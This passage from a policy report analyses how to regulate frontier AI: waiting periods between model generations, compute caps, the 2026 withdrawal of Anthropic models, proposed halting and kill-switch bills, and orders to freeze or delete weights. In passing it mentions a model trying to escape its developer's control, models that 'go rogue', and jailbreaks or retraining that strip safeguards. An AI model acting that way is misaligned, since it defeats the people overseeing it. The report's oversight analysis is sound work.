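Measurement is a more basic problem. The length of software task that models can complete has doubled about every four months by METR's estimate, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Suppose the agency allowed one doubling every six months. A developer that kept up the recent pace would achieve 1.5 doublings in that time and break the rule by half a doubling. If the error in each measurement is about 0.9 doublings, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, and the errors are independent, the difference between two measurements has a standard error of

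√(0.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.3 doublings

The violation would be much smaller than the uncertainty. Using the same tasks for both models would cancel some of the error, and measuring over a longer period would also help, but the excess after two years would still be only two doublings. A regulator could detect a sudden leap this way, but not a developer moderately exceeding the limit.

Inputs such as training compute are easier to measure and to limit in advance, but a limit on compute doesn't restrict improvements in training methods. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year (*h* = 5) and training efficiency improves threefold a year (*g* = 3), what developers can achieve grows as if compute had risen 15-fold a year. If the agency held *h* to 2, that growth would fall to sixfold, and progress that used to take a year would take about a year and a half.

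Using AI to do AI research could cancel that slowdown. If it doubled the pace of efficiency gains, developers would make two years' progress in one and *g* would rise from 3 to 9. Even with compute limited to doubling each year, combined growth would be 18-fold a year, more than before the limit. Tighter limits on compute should also slow research, because researchers need compute for experiments. But the possibility of faster research is a good reason for the draft to cover human oversight as well as inputs.

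The draft gives the agency considerable discretion, which is hard to avoid when nobody knows the right rate of growth, but this leaves developers unsure what they would have to do. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year (a *g* of 3), it would fall about fivefold in that time, even without AI systems helping with the research.

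### A waiting period between models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement that does not require measuring growth. It is one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A developer that had trained a new frontier model would have to wait before using it to develop the next one. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

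Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to develop future ones, except for safety research, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

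A simple model shows what such a wait does. Suppose the next generation needs *K* days of work at the speed of the old model, and the new model would speed the work up by a factor of *s*. The developer works at the old speed during a wait of *W* days and at the new speed afterwards, so the total time is

*W* + (*K* − *W*) / *s*

With *K* at 180 days, the results are as follows.

| Wait | Days per generation if the new model doubles the speed | Days per generation if it raises the speed tenfold | Most generations possible in a year |
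| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 | 18 | No limit |
| 14 days | 97 | 31 | 26 |
| 60 days | 120 | 72 | 6 |
| 90 days | 135 | 99 | 4 |

The wait delays development only slightly when AI speeds up the work a little, and much more when AI speeds it up a lot. With a twofold speed-up, Anthropic's 14-day wait adds a week. With a tenfold speed-up, a 90-day wait makes each generation take more than five times as long as it otherwise would. The rule is attractive because it tightens automatically as the danger grows. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

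AI development already shows some sign of speeding up. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei says today's models cannot build their successors on their own but may be able to soon.

The rule limits the number of generations but not the size of each step, though, so a developer could respond by making bigger changes each time. The rule would also need a clear date on which training ends. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and a copy from the final week may be almost as good at research as the finished model. If the wait starts only when training ends, the developer could use that copy in the meantime. If a developer updates a model every few days, the question of when training ends would come up repeatedly.

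The definitions must also settle whether the rule covers a smaller model that does not advance the frontier overall but is unusually good at AI research, and whether a developer may buy access to a rival's newest model while waiting to use its own. The exemption for safety research is sensible, since part of the rule's purpose is to give people time to study the model, but much of that research also makes models more useful. For example, a method for training a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research or as capabilities research.

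Someone inside the company would therefore have to check what the model was doing. Amodei wants independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. thezvi writes that the companies have so far given less than full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. With good access, evaluators should find compliance easier to check than a compute estimate, because they could look at which models staff and agents had used on a given day.

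### Would a slower pace be enough, or too much?

Critics who want a ban argue that a wait would still allow dangerous acceleration. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today", according to Common Dreams. Progress would also accelerate in the simple model. If AI raised the speed tenfold, a generation that takes 180 days without the new AI model's help would take 72 to 99 days under the proposed waits. That is about two to two and a half times as fast as before, though far slower than with no rule.

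Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so approving models one at a time could legitimize continued recklessness. This is a serious problem for any rule based on tests, but less so for a waiting period or a compute cap, which applies whatever the tests show. The agency would still have to judge the model when deciding whether to extend a waiting period.

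Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further by permanently prohibiting systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new agency had written safety rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that companies could be dissolved for breaking the ban and individuals could face 20 years in prison.

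A ban would avoid arguments about the right pace, but it would still need a threshold. Someone would have to decide when a model matched human performance across enough tasks. That decision would involve all the difficulties of capability tests, and the consequences of a mistake would be much more serious. The temporary pause would also need a definition of advanced development, most obviously a compute limit. The treaty proposals suggest that reasonable choices of limit could differ widely.

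President Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). His administration has preferred voluntary measures, including an accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes him as a likely obstacle to legislation even after Democrats take control of Congress in January.

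Some opponents distrust the people who would set the limits. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials with power over it. This criticism is fair, and it applies most strongly to the SAFE AI Act, under which an agency could choose both the measure and the limit. Le Pogam also thinks that rules only the largest laboratories can afford would let them shut out competitors. This objection is weaker against a waiting period than against expensive audits, because waiting requires few lawyers and a start-up that never trains a frontier model would not have to wait.

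Critics in both camps have questioned Anthropic's motives. David Sacks accused the company in June of racing ahead while asking the government to save people from it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who likes much of Amodei's essay, points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted contains none of the essay's stronger ideas. These criticisms are reasons to wait and see which bills the company supports, but they don't affect whether a waiting period would work.

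The strongest objection to any national limit is that other countries might not slow down. Amodei himself says that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, which is partly why he rejects a pause. In the simple model with a twofold speed-up, a 90-day wait lengthens each generation from 90 days to 135, so a developer falls about four months behind its old schedule every year. If Chinese companies kept to the old pace, they would close a gap of six to twelve months in one and a half to three years.

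That calculation probably overstates the loss, because Chinese developers learn from American models and might slow down too. Chip controls could also hold them back, and Amodei wants Congress to tighten those at the same time. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to manage the risk, and asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, he and the supporters of a ban mainly disagree about whether such an agreement is possible and verifiable. Otherwise, they disagree about the more basic question of whether developers can build these systems safely at any pace.

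## Approval, halting and withdrawal powers over AI models

Caps and waiting periods need someone who can stop a developer that ignores them. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, although Congress had passed no law on approving or withdrawing AI models. Several bills would now create such powers. The bills differ in who could stop a model, on what evidence and how quickly.

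### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* describes as longer than a product cycle.

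The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. According to NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), this ended weeks of talk in Washington about an "FDA for AI". But the same part of the order called for a government benchmark to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a compulsory system would also need.

Ten days later, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to the company's account, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Anthropic had to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality. The government did not publish the letter, but a US official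 confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

According to Transformer, officials were worried that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, might have given unapproved users Fable's hacking abilities. The administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic said the order might rest on a misunderstanding about the flaws. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process (Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026)).

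According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June and the models returned the next day. Withdrawing them had taken almost no time, because both ran only on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. But customers went nearly three weeks without tools they relied on, and had received no warning.

### Does this amount to licensing?

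On 26 June, OpenAI offered its next release, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together created a licence, though no single one did. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says much the same about the order and the two releases.

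Anthropic had already released its models, so the government used something like a call-in power followed by unwinding. OpenAI, by contrast, held back its general release until the government agreed, which is prior review in practice. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, although an ordinary licence would also have an application, published criteria, a deadline and a decision the developer could appeal. Two cases do not prove that every developer now needs permission.

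The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August and kept it secret. Conner's Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), notes that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers or who may read it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the dangerous tests classified but publishing a compute or capability threshold, which would at least tell developers whether they face review while revealing little to an attacker.

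How voluntary the framework is depends on what happens to a company that refuses to cooperate. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said the government will probably use export controls again in that case (Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*). The task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, although AP reports that such audits were voluntary in the accord the companies signed in September.

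Before the withdrawal, an article in Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have created compulsory permits and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt to do so without statutory authority. The Commerce Department avoided a court challenge on those grounds by basing its controls on export law. It lifted them after 18 days, which left little time for a lawsuit.

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had asked for limits on military uses of its models. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked a key designation and an appeals court upheld another. The dispute makes it hard to tell how much safety motivated the June order, especially because the government did not publish its reasons.

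The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that an administration could use the same powers against a model it considers "too woke" or biased. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model and approves a competitor's because his family has invested in the competitor. The Center does not oppose a power to restrict models, but wants Congress to make it temporary and add mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

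### What the proposed powers would allow

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Of the three main bills, it comes closest to ordinary licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The table compares it with other proposals and with the EU's existing power.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | Grounds for stopping a model | Timing |
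| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer does not have approval | Before release |
| American AI Security Act | Government reviewer | The result of the review | 30 days, with a possible extension, then deemed approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | By emergency order |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Before release, or by emergency order |
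| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident | After consulting other agencies |
| AEGIS draft | A court | Imminent risk of mass casualties or very costly damage | When the court grants an order |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed period |

The three main bills also differ over who gathers the evidence. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external use, and the models would have to meet government safety standards. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations for testing, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

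Government testers would see dangerous results first-hand, but the government would have to recruit them from a field where companies pay very well. Independent testing organisations could probably grow faster. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment supports them as a way to build capacity beyond hurried responses by the executive branch, in comments collected in *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But they might be too lenient with the developers they depend on for work. The July version of the FRONTIER Act therefore requires them to hold a government licence and includes rules on conflicts of interest.

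If the law sets no safety standard, a power to block models leaves a lot to the official's judgement. With a standard, the developer knows what to aim for and a court can check whether the model met it. But the earlier difficulties with capability tests suggest that the first version of a standard will be poor. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay might be enough time to write a standard, but models may have changed a great deal by then.

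### When the reviewer misses the deadline

The American AI Security Act would give the government 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension. If the government missed the deadline, the model would be deemed approved. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but it can let a dangerous model through because the regulator was short of staff.

In a hypothetical case, a regulator can review three models a month and developers submit five. With deemed approval after 30 days, two models a month go through without a full review. If developers have to wait for a decision instead, 24 models are waiting after a year, and a new submission joins an eight-month queue. A 30-day extension hardly helps, because it delays some releases by a month without increasing the number of models the regulator can review.

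More staff would solve the problem, but a regulator may not get them. The EPA had such a backlog of low-volume chemicals. With a fixed staff, the regulator can do better by choosing which cases to examine. If it reviews the three most worrying of the five models and lets the others through, the deadline does much less harm.

Developers could exploit the 30-day deadline by submitting several versions of a model at once or by sending essential evidence on day 28. A law could start the 30 days only when the file is complete and pause them while the regulator waits for answers. The regulator could then delay its decision by repeatedly asking questions, so the law should probably limit the number of pauses.

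The best default when a regulator doesn't respond in time also depends on whether it can act later. The FDA can let a drug trial begin after 30 days without a response partly because it can stop the trial afterwards. Deemed approval is similarly tolerable for a hosted model, which people use through the developer's servers, but it makes much less sense for a release that nobody can reverse.

### Emergency orders

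Emergency powers apply once a model is in use, or about to be. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, reports that this means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The revised bill still includes a power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the act became law.

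A damage threshold alone does not tell an official when to act, because it leaves out how likely the damage is. Let *q* be the chance that a halt prevents a disaster, *H* the harm from that disaster and *D* the cost of the halt. On average, the halt is worthwhile when

*q* × *H* > *D*

Suppose a popular model is worth $25 million a day to its users and developer, so a 20-day halt costs $500 million. If the disaster would cause $1 billion of damage, the halt is worthwhile only if *q* is above 50%. If the damage would be $50 billion, the threshold falls to 1%. When a bill refers only to an "imminent" risk, officials and judges have to choose the threshold themselves, and they may well disagree.

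The AI Kill Switch Act would instead tie government intervention to incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast, a company would have to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. An attack by AI agents may be over before the report arrives. The bill would also require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, which may be more useful because a company without that ability might be unable to obey a shutdown order. Rules for this requirement would be due 90 days after the law passes.

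An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). This exception is reasonable, since a company should not risk a shutdown because it looked for dangerous behaviour and found some. But it should cover only incidents that stay within the test environment, because the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began inside a test.

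Penalties must also be high enough to make a company obey. Under the Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Violating an order under the July FRONTIER Act could bring criminal charges and a civil penalty of up to $10 million. A developer with $36.5 billion of annual revenue takes in $100 million a day, so these fines might not stop it from ignoring an order for a week, and the threat of prosecution would probably matter more.

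The AEGIS draft would leave the decision to a court. The government could obtain an order only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Judges would give developers some protection against a hostile administration, and courts can act within a day or so in an emergency. The imminence requirement is the bigger restriction. A model that could help someone develop a biological weapon over six months is dangerous, but a judge might not consider the risk imminent until the work was nearly finished.

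A new law could leave the government with less power than it has now. Hashim says Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which he considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic might reply that the existing power rests on a strained use of export law. It would still be odd to replace that power with one that is harder to use in an emergency.

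A compromise would let an official halt a model immediately, but only for a short period unless a court extended it. The government would have to show a judge its evidence, in private if necessary. Similarly, a restraining order that a federal court issues without hearing the other side generally expires after 14 days unless the court extends it. By comparison, the June controls lasted 18 days.

Shutdown powers may have better political prospects than licensing. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In September senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

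### Powers in Europe and California

The EU already has a statutory power to withdraw models. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

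The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. Most cases will probably end this way. Such commitments resemble the agreements that the Federal Reserve signs with weakened financial holding companies. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but this could take years, judging by the LetterOne and Illumina cases.

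EU product law generally distinguishes withdrawal, which keeps products from reaching new users, from recall, which also deals with products people already have. The difference matters a lot for a model that people have downloaded, but disappears for a hosted model, because the developer can cut off all its users at once.

The Article 93 power covers only the EU market, so a developer could block European users and keep operating elsewhere, including in its own research laboratories. California's November report recommends a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. That power could have more practical force because several of the largest developers have their headquarters in the state. But a state order that affected customers across the country would almost certainly face a lawsuit over whether California may regulate business in other states.

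### Stopping, freezing and deleting a model

Unwinding a merger means separating two businesses. An AI model is a set of numbers in a file, which its developer can copy, store, switch off or delete, so a regulator has to specify what the developer must do with it.

| Order | What it stops | What is still possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End outside access | Use by customers | Use inside the company |
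| Bar internal use | The company's own research and coding with the model | Restarting the model from stored files |
| Freeze the weights (the model's parameters) | Running, copying or further training the model | Using it again if the regulator lifts the order |
| Delete the weights | Use of the deleted copies | Retraining the model, or using a copy that nobody found |

The June directive, as Anthropic described it, applied only to foreign nationals, so American employees could apparently have kept using both models. That may have been enough to address a worry about hackers among the customers, but not a model that was helping to build its successor or trying to escape its developer's control. An order for those cases has to cover internal use. The SAFE AI Act would address the problem earlier by requiring tests before internal deployment. Dario Amodei's outline for legislation, as reported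 in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally.

Freezing a model suits cases where the evidence may change. The company keeps an encrypted copy that it cannot run, perhaps because an outside body holds part of the key. If researchers fix the problem, the model can return to use. Inspectors can examine the company's storage and logs, but they cannot prove that nobody made another copy. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a single drive, and someone could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

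A developer ordered to delete a model's weights would still have its training data, code and chips. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the previous section could repeat a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 29 days, so the order would delay the developer by about a month unless it also banned training the same kind of model again. Deletion would also destroy evidence that investigators might need. Freezing the weights is usually better, except where the main danger is that someone will steal them.

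A regulator must also decide what to do about models derived from the withdrawn one. A fine-tuned version contains most of the original and probably shares its dangerous abilities. A distilled model contains none of the original parameters but may have learned the same skills. The original may also have generated training data or some of the code for an otherwise new model.

### The precedent of the FTC's deletion orders

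The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models before, but over their handling of users' data. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about its use of facial recognition, to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with their photos and videos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from children's data that its Kurbo app had collected without proper parental consent.

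In 2023 the FTC also banned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid had wrongly accused customers of shoplifting because of false matches. It had to delete the images and the algorithms built from them, and tell other companies that had received the images to do the same.

These orders show that an American regulator can require a company to give up a trained model, and can follow the material beyond the company that collected it. But they came from settlements, so no court decided in those cases how far the power extends. The companies had obtained or used personal data unlawfully, so an order against a dangerous model trained on lawful data would need a different legal basis. The models were also relatively small and specialised, and deleting them did not disrupt thousands of other businesses.

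The order against Everalbum covered models developed "in whole or in part" with users' data. The same wording would be very broad for a frontier developer. In the earlier example of a 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP model, an older model had generated 200 billion of the 15 trillion training tokens, or 1.3%. If the regulator ordered the developer to delete the older model and everything derived from it, the developer would also have to delete the newer model and any later model trained on the newer one's output. Within a few generations, the order could cover nearly every model the company had.

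A narrower test would cover only derived models that are dangerous. The regulator could order developers to freeze every derived model, then lift the freeze on those that did not show the dangerous ability in tests. Fine-tuned and distilled versions would probably fail more often than a model trained on only a few documents generated by the original. This would work only if developers kept records of which models had contributed to which, so a law should require those records in advance.

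The FTC may soon have to consider such questions. The Cato Institute reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, though that does not mean it will seek a deletion order.

### Why published weights cannot come back

All these orders assume that the regulator can find whoever has the model, but that assumption fails after an open-weight release. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, and a person with a fast home connection can download it in under half an hour. After that, the developer cannot switch it off, update its safeguards or see how people use it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For example, a regulator can stop a developer before publication or order large websites to remove the file, but neither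 step deletes the copies people already have.

A developer can do little to recover model weights once they leak, as Meta found in 2023. It gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies had already spread. The model had modest abilities, and nobody with a copy was legally required to report it.

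Under the cost test, a power to unwind can raise the exemption threshold. In the report's running example, the threshold without this power was $40 million of potential harm. If a regulator can prevent 60% of the harm from a bad hosted model by withdrawing it, *u* is 0.6 and the threshold rises to $40 million / 0.4 = $100 million. For an open-weight model, *u* is close to zero and the threshold stays at about $40 million. A release that would deserve an exemption if hosted may therefore need review if the developer plans to publish the weights.

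Open models also have benefits that hosted ones do not. Outside researchers can study them in detail, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' data to another company. Delaying them may therefore cost society more. In the example, review and delay would have to cost $50,000 per case instead of $20,000 to justify giving the open model the same $100 million threshold. Costs that high are possible, but supporters of a blanket exemption for open models would need to demonstrate them. They would also have to account for the fact that anyone with the weights can retrain a model to ignore its safety training.

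The EU already excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. This is sensible because the exemption ends where a mistake would do the most harm.

Developers could also release in stages, offering a model through their own servers for a few months before publishing the weights. As with the two-period project in the first section, this would let a regulator see some results while stopping was still easy.

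Allowing a model to be hosted first and published later works only if the hosted stage reveals the danger. A hosted model refuses many harmful requests, so a few months without incident may show only that its safeguards work, and users will soon remove those from the published version. Before the regulator approves publication, testers should try to remove the safeguards from a copy and see what it can do.

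In the United States, requiring permission to publish weights might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly to keep a film off the screen and prove its case there. A similar rule could keep weights unpublished during a short review without relying on deemed approval, because the government would have to persuade a judge to block publication for longer.

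Reviewing an open model achieves little if people can already download one that is just as capable, so exempting models no better than those already available would save a lot of work. The exemption would have to be worded carefully, however. If it covered any open model that scored up to 10% higher than the best one already published, ten releases that each used the full 10% would raise the top score by about 160% without any review. The regulator should instead compare each release with the last open model it reviewed, so that a series of small improvements eventually requires approval.
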